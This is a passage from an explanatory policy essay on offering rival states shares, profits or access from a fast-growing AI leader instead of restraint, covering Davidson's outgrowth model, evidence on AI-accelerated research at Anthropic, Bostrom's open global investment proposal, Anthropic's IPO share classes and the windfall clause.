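# Sharing the returns of a fast-growing AI power instead of restraining it

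## How faster AI growth threatens others, and what could be shared

Proposals to share the returns of artificial intelligence (AI) start from the worry that if AI lets one country or company grow much faster than everyone else, the others may soon be unable to resist it. They then have a reason to hold it back while they still can, through sanctions, sabotage or war, or to race it with whatever systems they can build. One answer is to give them a stake in the growth so that they need not stop it, through shares in the leading companies, a pledged part of the profits, a treaty that spreads the gains, or a joint project. Many of these schemes offer returns (income, profits and other material gains) more readily than control, which is the power to decide who builds an AI capability, how they use it, and whether they sell or withhold it. The main dispute is whether returns alone can remove the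 threat.

Governments already compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The White House's January 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* discusses whether AI will bring a second such divergence, and presents the administration's policies as groundwork for "American AI dominance". That gives other governments reason to think their countries would fall behind if that happened.

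### Growth without aggression

A larger economy can support a stronger military. If a country's output is ten times its rival's and it spends 2 per cent of that output on its armed forces, the rival must spend 20 per cent of its own to match it. The richer country will often have better technology as well. This threatens the rival even if the richer country's present government is friendly and doesn't want a military advantage, because the rival has to plan for later governments too.

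A difference in growth rates is worse than a difference in size because it compounds. If two economies start equal and one grows at 3 per cent a year and the other at 10, the faster one will be nearly twice as large after ten years and seven times as large after thirty. As long as the difference in growth lasts, the slower country becomes less able to resist or bargain every year. A state that expects to be helpless in a decade may think attacking the leader's data centres now is less risky than submitting later.

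Nuclear weapons limit how far a richer state can coerce a poorer one that has them. The United States has an economy some fifteen times Russia's and about a thousand times North Korea's, but it can dictate to neither because both could respond with a nuclear strike. Most states have no nuclear weapons, though, and a state far enough ahead in technology might eventually learn to destroy or intercept an opponent's missiles, which would weaken the deterrent.

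### Outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through economic growth alone, without breaking any international norm. He labels the analysis speculative. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a lead large enough for complete world domination. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop such a country, which is the reaction that sharing schemes are meant to prevent.

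In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to break this pattern once machines can do physical work too. A country could then spend its output on more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and that labour would produce more output. He models the result with a hyperbolic equation:

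*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

*Y₀* is the country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The economy grows at a rate of *kY*, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate. If a leader is twice the size of a follower and initially grows at 3 per cent a year, the follower initially grows at 1.5 per cent. The leader is five times as large as the follower after 25 years, eleven times after 30, and about a hundred times after 33. Output in the equation becomes infinite soon after that, so the equation can describe only a phase, which ends when limits on resources or technology slow growth.

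The gap becomes this large only if growth becomes very fast. When both economies grow at 3 per cent a year, one that is 50 per cent larger is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead is worth seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

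Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with one another grow as a single unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to go alone, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson considers this within reach. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in the American economy relative to the rest would take the United States to about 70 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

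Once past that threshold, a leader does not need to accept any deal. It could in principle accept only trades that leave it free to outgrow its partners, who would get richer in absolute terms but still end up unable to resist it. Gains from trade are a kind of shared return, so Davidson's model already includes a case where sharing returns makes everyone richer without removing the threat.

No country is self-sufficient. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to do without it. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss from a sudden break, or separate its economy gradually. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half the world's output would still have more than half, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover.

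Davidson finds the spread of technology a harder problem. A leader has to make discoveries, while followers can copy them, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing used to produce an answer, and he thinks even that graph made it much easier to reproduce similar systems. Customers who pay for access to an AI model can train their own systems on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

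Trade also spreads technology to other countries. AI's intellectual work is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. Davidson gives the example of a German factory whose staff build new robots on instructions from American AI. The robots are in Germany, and if several American companies compete for the contract, the German firm may keep most of the gain. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to forbid sales that make American companies richer.

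The strength of this objection depends on what AI the followers can use. People need months or years to take a product apart and reproduce it. If the leader's research runs at a hundred times human speed, a copy made at human speed is obsolete by the time it is finished. If the followers have AI nearly as good, or can rent the leader's, copying speeds up along with invention and they stay close behind. So access to capable models may protect a follower in a way that cash does not, and a leader determined to stay ahead would have good reason to withhold it.

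Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. Davidson thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind. Members of such an alliance would have reason to worry about being left behind next, because if 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. He doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a breakaway. He adds that a lead that would otherwise fade could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

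A single company would find all this harder. Davidson imagines a firm with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, the firm would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though he later came to think faster doubling more plausible if a burst of software progress came first. The company would also have to keep its own government from stepping in, which the government would have very strong security reasons to do. He calls the outcome plausible but unlikely.

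### How much compounding is visible in 2026

Nobody has yet seen a national economy pull ahead of others like this. But there is evidence from 2026 about one feedback loop that could drive such growth, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. People in the field call its stronger forms recursive self-improvement. Public benchmarks cannot show how far the loop has gone, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

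In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it at AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

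However, the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it produces results. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Part of the reason may be the time AI agents spend waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents have worked more hours than its human staff since March, but spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for an instruction, a decision or an approval.

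Newer evidence points to a faster pace. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October, then published its findings on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, puts the speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the improvement to the use of AI in research and did not think that growth in computing power explained it.

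The two findings are more compatible than they first appear, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared this year's progress with an earlier period's. If AI accounts for four fifths of the speed-up METR found, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

METR itself named most of the weak points in its estimate. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and the period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its case. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown others how to go faster. He also accepted that the cuts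 make METR's work harder to check. Unless its intelligence services can learn more, a foreign government judging how worried to be has only the evidence available to the public.

A doubled pace could be a single step up or the start of a run that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. In their simplified model this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

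*(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1*

The return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The response of research effort to capability must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

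Cunningham and colleagues had only rough data for estimating the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Engineers surveyed at Anthropic reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true number lower still. Staff surveys are weak evidence in any case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to the sample size and framing of its survey.

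But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the return on the latest few points may be well above it. The economists say the return has been rising, and two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". An outsider might not notice when the threshold is crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* presents a model in which AI research can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and in which progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. METR's figure of 1.9 is compatible with AI research that amplifies itself and with research that does not.

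There is little evidence so far that faster AI research speeds up the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, to accelerate before the broad ones that raise output across the economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. So the compounding that Davidson describes has at most begun inside AI laboratories. That might not reassure a rival, because the same economists warn that small differences in technical skill between AI developers could lead to large gaps in what their systems can do and in the power that follows.

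### What a leader could share

Company law already allows a company to share its returns without sharing control. An ordinary share usually carries both a claim on profits and a vote on who runs the company, but a company can also issue shares that pay dividends and carry no vote. An investor could therefore hold a claim to a third of the profits and have no say in what the company builds. Even then, directors generally decide whether to pay a dividend or reinvest the money. The host state, which has legal and physical power over the leading AI developer, can also block exports or seize assets whatever the shareholders prefer, so even voting shares give a foreign government less control than they appear to.

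For states, the corresponding distinction is between benefit-sharing and power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives other states gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver. Power-sharing gives them technology, decision rights or security capabilities that do change it. The line is blurred because even money, the standard example of a benefit, can buy chips and weapons, so a large enough payment that the giver can never take back amounts to power.

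Income is the simplest thing to share, whether as aid, dividends or payments from a fund. The receiver can easily tell whether the money has arrived, and money already spent is hard to take back, but next year's payment still depends on the payer.

A leader can share AI models while limiting what others get. It might offer its best general model or one built for a single purpose such as medicine, and its current generation or one a few generations old. It might also run the model at full speed or slow it down. If users reach the model through the owner's servers, the owner can watch what they do and cut them off at any time.

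Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. A leader could let others use its compute only to run existing models, which would help them without letting them build a competitor. If it handed over compute without restrictions, they could also use it to train competing models.

The technology that could be shared includes algorithms, defences against missiles or engineered diseases, and model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Once another state has a copy, the original owner cannot switch it off. Sharing weights is therefore a clear case of power-sharing, while giving access through the owner's servers usually is not.

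Votes and vetoes give others a say in decisions, and they vary just as widely. The leader gives up little by inviting others to suggest safety tests, but it gives up real control if they can veto the training or release of its next model.

What the leader must offer depends on what it wants in return. Modest benefits may persuade an ally to adopt common safety rules. If the leader wants a rival to give up its own advanced AI programme, money and revocable access may not be enough, because the rival would have little left if the payments and access ended.

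The leader may later be strong enough to break the deal without consequences, and it cannot prove now that it will honor the agreement. A rival that foresees this commitment problem may refuse terms that would leave both sides better off, even if the leader is sincere.

Supporters of open shareholding would let investors and governments around the world buy into the companies that build AGI, so that a rival's citizens own part of what they might otherwise want to stop. Bostrom calls his version open global investment. Supporters of pledged payments would leave ownership unchanged and have the leader promise money or access in advance. For instance, a windfall clause binds a company to give away part of any extremely large profits. Supporters of joint control think a promise of income is worth too little without a say in decisions, and propose projects in which several states govern the technology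 together.

Others argue that none of these can replace restraint, meaning limits on how fast or how far anyone develops the technology. They doubt that a leader can bind itself to its promises, and they point out that sharing profits does not make a dangerous system safe. OpenAI, one of the companies that would do the sharing, wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

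## Letting rivals buy shares in the leading AI companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies should build AGI under government regulation, and that people and governments anywhere, including the host state's rivals, should be able to buy shares in those companies. The host would promise not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model, so he is arguing partly against change, and especially against nationalising AI development. He presents the model as an option to compare with others, without strong conviction. He published the paper in July 2025 and revised it in August.

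### A company that foreign governments could own

In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads the development of AGI. Private investors, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy its shares on a stock exchange. Rival powers can also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company.

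All the shares would pay out profits but carry different numbers of votes. A Class A share would have one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000, though he chose these numbers only as an illustration. Anyone in the world might buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy Class B and Class C shares. The founders might receive some of the Class C shares. He would prefer to spread votes as widely as profits.

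Class C holders can control such a company with very few shares. Suppose one share in a thousand is Class C and the rest are Class A. The Class C holders would receive a thousandth of the profits but cast just over half the votes. A rival state that had bought Class A shares up to the 20 per cent limit would receive a fifth of the profits but cast a tenth of the votes.

The US government would keep its power to regulate. It could ban a product it thought unsafe, stop work on more advanced models until they met its standards, and vet technical staff to prevent espionage. But it would give up some of its power to take the company over. Its leaders would periodically pledge not to nationalise AGI Corp or impose confiscatory taxes on it. Bostrom would like these pledges written into laws and treaties, but thinks informal ones are better than nothing.

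He also wants physical obstacles to seizure. If many of the company's data centres were abroad, the United States could not capture everything by seizing those at home, and if it broke its word, other governments could seize the ones on their own soil. A more elaborate scheme would give several countries a cryptographic key each, which they would use to send regular signed messages to the American data centres. The data centres would stop working unless enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to halt the company's work.

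The keys let a rival country help switch off the leader's data centres, which gives it some control over the technology, so they are a form of power-sharing. Class A shares are much closer to benefit-sharing. The model's effect on a rival therefore depends heavily on how much of it a government adopts. The shares are the easiest part to adopt because companies already sell them.

### Why a stake might reduce hostility

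Courts have enforced property rights for centuries, and Bostrom thinks these rights may be more reliable than an institution that governments invent for AGI. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to follow due process and pay just compensation when it takes property. Foreign shareholders can rely on the amendment in American courts. A treaty offers less protection, because Congress can override it with a later law and leave the other party with no remedy in the United States.

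His main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, and to continue after the war unless both sides agreed to stop. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and the British had to recreate the technology at great expense. If Britain had owned shares in a company instead, it could at least have sued.

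But the law protects some owners better than others. The Trading with the Enemy Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are aimed at owners such as rival states. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has used these laws to freeze or seize foreign property during security crises, though often with judicial review or later compensation.

Compensation may also fail to replace what the owner lost. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868, then took the land in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. If the US government bought out a rival's AI shares at a fair price, the rival would be paid but would have no further claim on the growth that worried it.

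Bostrom's second reason is that if politicians and wealthy investors in many countries own part of an AI company, they have a motive to defend that ownership against government seizure. Multinationals building infrastructure in countries with uncertain law bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. AI companies may need such allies more than arms manufacturers do. An arms manufacturer can spread factories across important political districts, whereas an AI company employs few people relative to its value and may be blamed for job losses.

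Shared ownership with American investors protects the company better than it protects each shareholder. American investors would resist a nationalisation that cost them money, but they would have little financial reason to resist a freeze on Chinese holdings alone. They might even gain if the government cancelled those shares.

The third reason, which bears most directly on the threat between states, is that a rival that would otherwise lose from the leader's success can profit from it by owning shares, and would then lose money by sabotaging it. Members of the rival's elite may have their own savings in the company, and voting shares would give them at least some say in what the company builds. Bostrom thinks this might make a rival somewhat less willing to join a dangerous race.

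He considers the argument that large stakes are unnecessary because, if AGI produced astronomical wealth, a tiny holding or a little charity might satisfy almost any personal need. Someone with ten solar systems lives about as well as someone with a thousand galaxies. He replies that many people and governments also care about how much they have compared with others. This concern with relative wealth supports offering them bigger stakes, but it also weakens the case for shares as a source of security, since a state can collect dividends and still fall further behind.

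Bostrom also values the model because it could start immediately. It needs no new treaty and little public money, and the existing companies would probably prefer it to a government takeover. Starting immediately is an advantage if AGI is only a few years away, because states could take longer than that to negotiate a joint project.

### Is world share ownership fairer than a national project?

Bostrom argues that a company would be fairer than a government project, contrary to what many people would expect. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for global wealth, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth as a whole.

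He then imagines that the US government nationalises AGI development and gives every American an equal stake. Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is about 0.96. By this measure, open shareholding is slightly more equal than a wholly US-owned project, even on the generous assumption that all Americans share equally.

The calculation assumes that people would own the leading AI company in the same proportions as they own shares in general. But founders and early investors usually hold much more of a young company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders together held about 1.7 billion shares, going by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion, roughly a tenth of the company. An investor in Nairobi who buys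 shares today pays more than the founders did.

The comparison also omits the ways a national project could share with foreigners. An American government that owned AGI could pay into an international fund or provide cheap access abroad. Bostrom counts the taxes governments would collect from shareholders as a further advantage of his model, and he recognises elsewhere in the paper that the host state would receive most of the tax on the company itself.

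The Gini figures for ownership also don't measure control. With the share classes in his example, a few founders could hold most of the votes while millions of people owned most of the shares. Even with ordinary shares, fund managers often vote on savers' behalf. He cites an estimate that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He compares this to voters delegating power to elected politicians, but a saver who dislikes how a fund votes can only move their money.

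The coefficient also compares individuals, but the danger of sabotage or war comes from states. A distribution could become more equal among the world's people without giving Russia or China any more reason to feel safe. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person in either case, but suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

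### Rivals may build their own AI anyway

Bostrom writes that countries such as China may still pursue their own AGI even if they have invested heavily in the American company and are reasonably confident that the United States will respect their property. They would worry about access to the technology. AGI could plan military campaigns, fly drones and carry out cyberattacks, so the US government might forbid the company to sell its best systems abroad. A foreign shareholder would then profit from a technology that it could not use and that the United States could use against it.

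Assuming that the leader would always pay its rivals is a large concession, because it sets aside the commitment problem. Even then, the rivals would still have a reason to race.

He replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. If the US government ran a secret national project, or a few private investors owned the leading company, rivals would have the same fears but no share of the gains, so they would have more reason to build their own systems. He accepts that a stake is "certainly not enough" today to make them give up, but thinks it might make their efforts less urgent or smaller.

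He suggests that a stake might do more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carries an extreme risk of human extinction, or if an American company were so far ahead that competing with it was obviously futile. Rivals might then stop competing and rely on their share of the leading project.

The comparison supports open shareholding over the two alternatives he names, but he doesn't estimate how much less rivals would race. The situations he describes would also change rivals' behaviour even without shares. A government that believed racing would probably kill its own people would already have a reason to stop, although the prospect of a payout might make stopping easier. A government that could no longer catch up might choose sabotage.

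Some of the measures in his example could also make a rival more afraid. To give AGI Corp a large lead, the United States and cooperating governments could subsidise it and hinder its competitors, for instance by restricting access to advanced AI chips. The US could also offer high-vote shares to countries that help enforce such restrictions. China would then be invited to invest in an American company while the US government blocked the chips that Chinese companies needed. Beijing might accept that trade if it trusted the offer, but otherwise it would have more reason to speed up its own AI development.

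These measures apply to the version with a single company. Bostrom is neutral between that version and one with several competing companies, which is closer to the present and would let investors spread their money across the contenders. In both versions, the United States would keep its power to restrict chip exports. Bostrom suggests that governments could add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts if rivals needed stronger assurances, and he grants that a jointly run project might be better at providing them. Such agreements would directly address security concerns, which owning shares addresses only weakly.

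### What critics have said

Readers raised several objections when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, and Bostrom answered many of them there. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected to rewarding the founders and early investors of AGI companies. He wrote that he had declined to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he did not want to increase the risk of human extinction. In his view, open shareholding would legitimise an enormous windfall for people who had made the world more dangerous.

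Bostrom answered that societies do not usually confiscate money from people who invested under the existing rules, and that moral praise or blame may be a better response. Governments could still tax the winners more. He suggested an extra 10 per cent on incomes or capital gains above a trillion dollars, but thought that rates approaching 100 per cent would be incompatible with his model. Such a tax addresses part of the unfairness but does little to reduce the incentive to take risks, since a founder who expects to keep a large fraction of a trillion dollars still has a strong financial reason to continue.

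Another reader proposed making AI companies liable for near-disasters and requiring them to carry insurance for damages they couldn't pay themselves. Anthropic's prospectus suggests this would be difficult. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damages too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so other people would bear the rest.

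Another criticism is that the people who run a company can use it to gain influence that never appears in its profits. They might, for example, build a superintelligent system that favours them over everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, so a critic would have to show that companies are worse. He added that under his model either the company or the host government can block a project, whereas only the government can block a national project.

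Giving vetoes to both a company in the United States and the US government may well protect Americans better than a single veto, but it doesn't help a foreign rival much, because the rival holds neither. A foreign shareholder gets a veto only if the company gives it enough votes or the host country adopts something like the system of keys.

Some readers doubted that the model could work outside the United States. China has weaker investor protection, and its ruling party interferes more in companies and courts. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable rights, so the objection makes that version less likely without making it less desirable. That is logically correct, but if only American law can support the model, China must trust an American company and American courts, and it cannot offer the United States a comparable stake in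 return.

Others thought the proposal would let the companies do as they liked, and some wanted to stop AGI altogether. Bostrom pointed out that governments would regulate the companies. He agreed that his model does not suit people who want a complete halt, and said he thinks AI is more likely to be aligned (to act as its makers intend) than to be shut down. He intends the model for the years before superintelligence, and expects governance to need fundamental changes after that. Owners who had become very rich and powerful by then might block those changes.

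### Who owns the developers in 2026

When Bostrom wrote, investors could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta on a stock exchange, but not in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. He noted that such companies stayed private partly because going public would force them to disclose strategic information and could weaken their founders' control. One reader replied that private individuals could hardly buy significant stakes, and that the first step towards Bostrom's model would be to require the companies to go public.

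Two of the three have since gone public without any such requirement. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June. Anthropic broke that record on 19 November by raising $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Suppliers and partners including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, which valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

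OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has postponed its listing to 2027, calling the moment "ill-advised" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026). After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's board, held about 26 per cent. Later funding rounds will have changed those figures.

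Anthropic's listing is the closest thing yet to a test of Bostrom's design, and it separates profits from votes even more sharply than his example does. International Business Times lists five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | One share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters |
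| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| N | Mostly strategic partners | No votes except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |

Class A holders together have 49.9 per cent of the vote on general matters. The founders decide by majority how to cast their single Class F share, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. According to the prospectus, buyers cannot change the result of a shareholder vote or a board election "regardless of how they vote". The trust elects four of the seven directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

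The founders could lose control of Anthropic. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Foreign investors would have a larger share of the votes but still couldn't choose most of the board.

At least one foreign state already owns a small part of Anthropic, though it is a friendly one. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested more than $4.5 billion and owns about 1 per cent of the company, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). If those are Class A shares, they carry roughly half a per cent of the vote. GIC also agreed in August to build data centres with Anthropic and the investment manager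 Macquarie. That deal may give Singapore more practical influence than its votes do, particularly if any of the data centres are in Singapore.

Reaching the 20 per cent limit in Bostrom's example would be expensive for a rival. At the offer price, a fifth of Anthropic would have cost about $300 billion, counting all the shares the company is due to issue. The public offering covered only about 5 per cent of the company on the same count. Buying in the offering would also have helped pay for the leader's next models. One LessWrong commenter suggested that governments buy only existing shares from other investors, which would give the company no new capital.

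Shareholders may also wait a long time for cash. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so for some years shareholders' gains are likely to come from a rising share price rather than dividends. A rival that wanted money for its own defence would have to sell its stake.

American investment screening makes it harder for foreign states to buy influence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can block a foreign attempt to acquire a controlling interest and sometimes a large minority stake. Bostrom writes that investors may also have to accept a cap on foreign ownership or limits on their votes and access to information. A 2018 law also lets the committee review small stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor gets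 a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. A foreign government can usually buy a stake more easily if it gets none of these.

Bostrom recognises that the purest version of his proposal would need special waivers for countries that have strained relations with the United States or are under American sanctions. Without these waivers, the states with most reason to fear the leader would find it hardest to buy shares.

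Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar distinction between money and power. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, he wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he expected this to enrich dictators. He thought it would be very difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. But he opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because he thought it dangerous to let authoritarian governments hold that part of the AI supply chain. Bostrom would put data centres abroad so that other states could seize them if the leader cheated. Amodei did not want to give the Gulf states that kind of leverage.

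The market has moved towards Bostrom's model in one respect, which is that many more people can now own part of a leading AI developer, including people in rival countries, if their own governments and American sanctions allow it. Their shares give them a claim on returns but almost no control, and the US government has not made the pledges against expropriation that his model requires.

### Public funds that hold AI shares

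Most people, even in rich countries, have little money to buy shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares in its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), but that helps only those with savings to invest. Several proposals would have governments buy AI shares on behalf of all their citizens.

Bostrom points to four proposals as compatible with his model. Casey, Roy and Rockall proposed an "AI bond" for the United Kingdom in 2024, and Epstein called in 2025 for sovereign wealth funds dedicated to transformative AI. Barnard and Hillebrandt, and Svarc and Hillebrandt, also argue that governments should borrow money and invest it in AI companies. Barnard and Hillebrandt present this as a hedge against unemployment. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies should become more valuable, and the government can use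 the gains to support those who lose their jobs. If AI falls short of expectations, fewer people need that support, but the government still has to repay what it borrowed.

Governments have also begun to take direct stakes in technology companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Taxpayers would gain if the shares rose, and the stake gave the government little control beyond what it already had through regulation and export rules.

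A government could instead use a stake to gain control. Bostrom mentions the "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions no matter how few other shares it owns. He considers a government-held golden share a mild form of nationalisation. If the host state held one in a leading AI company, foreign investors would have even less influence.

Public funds mainly share returns within their own country. An American fund that owned a tenth of Anthropic might make Americans more willing to accept rapid AI growth, but it would send nothing to China and would give Washington another reason to want the company to win. A British fund that bought American AI shares would send some of the returns abroad, but only to an ally. A public fund could reassure a rival only if the rival owned it, and the rival's shares would then be as exposed as any other foreign investor's.

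## Promises to pay out AI profits or share access

A country that owns no AI shares could still receive some of the returns if the leading companies or their governments promised them in advance. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed the best-known promise of this kind in *The Windfall Clause*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, and OpenAI was among their funders. Under their proposal, an AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits, including to people in other countries, if those profits ever became enormous.

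### How the windfall clause works

The clause compares a company's yearly profit, before income tax, with the output of the whole world. A fixed sum in dollars would be a poor trigger, because a profit that looks extraordinary today might look modest in a much larger economy. O'Keefe and colleagues treat about 1 per cent of world output as the start of a windfall. Their example schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each band of profit:

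| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

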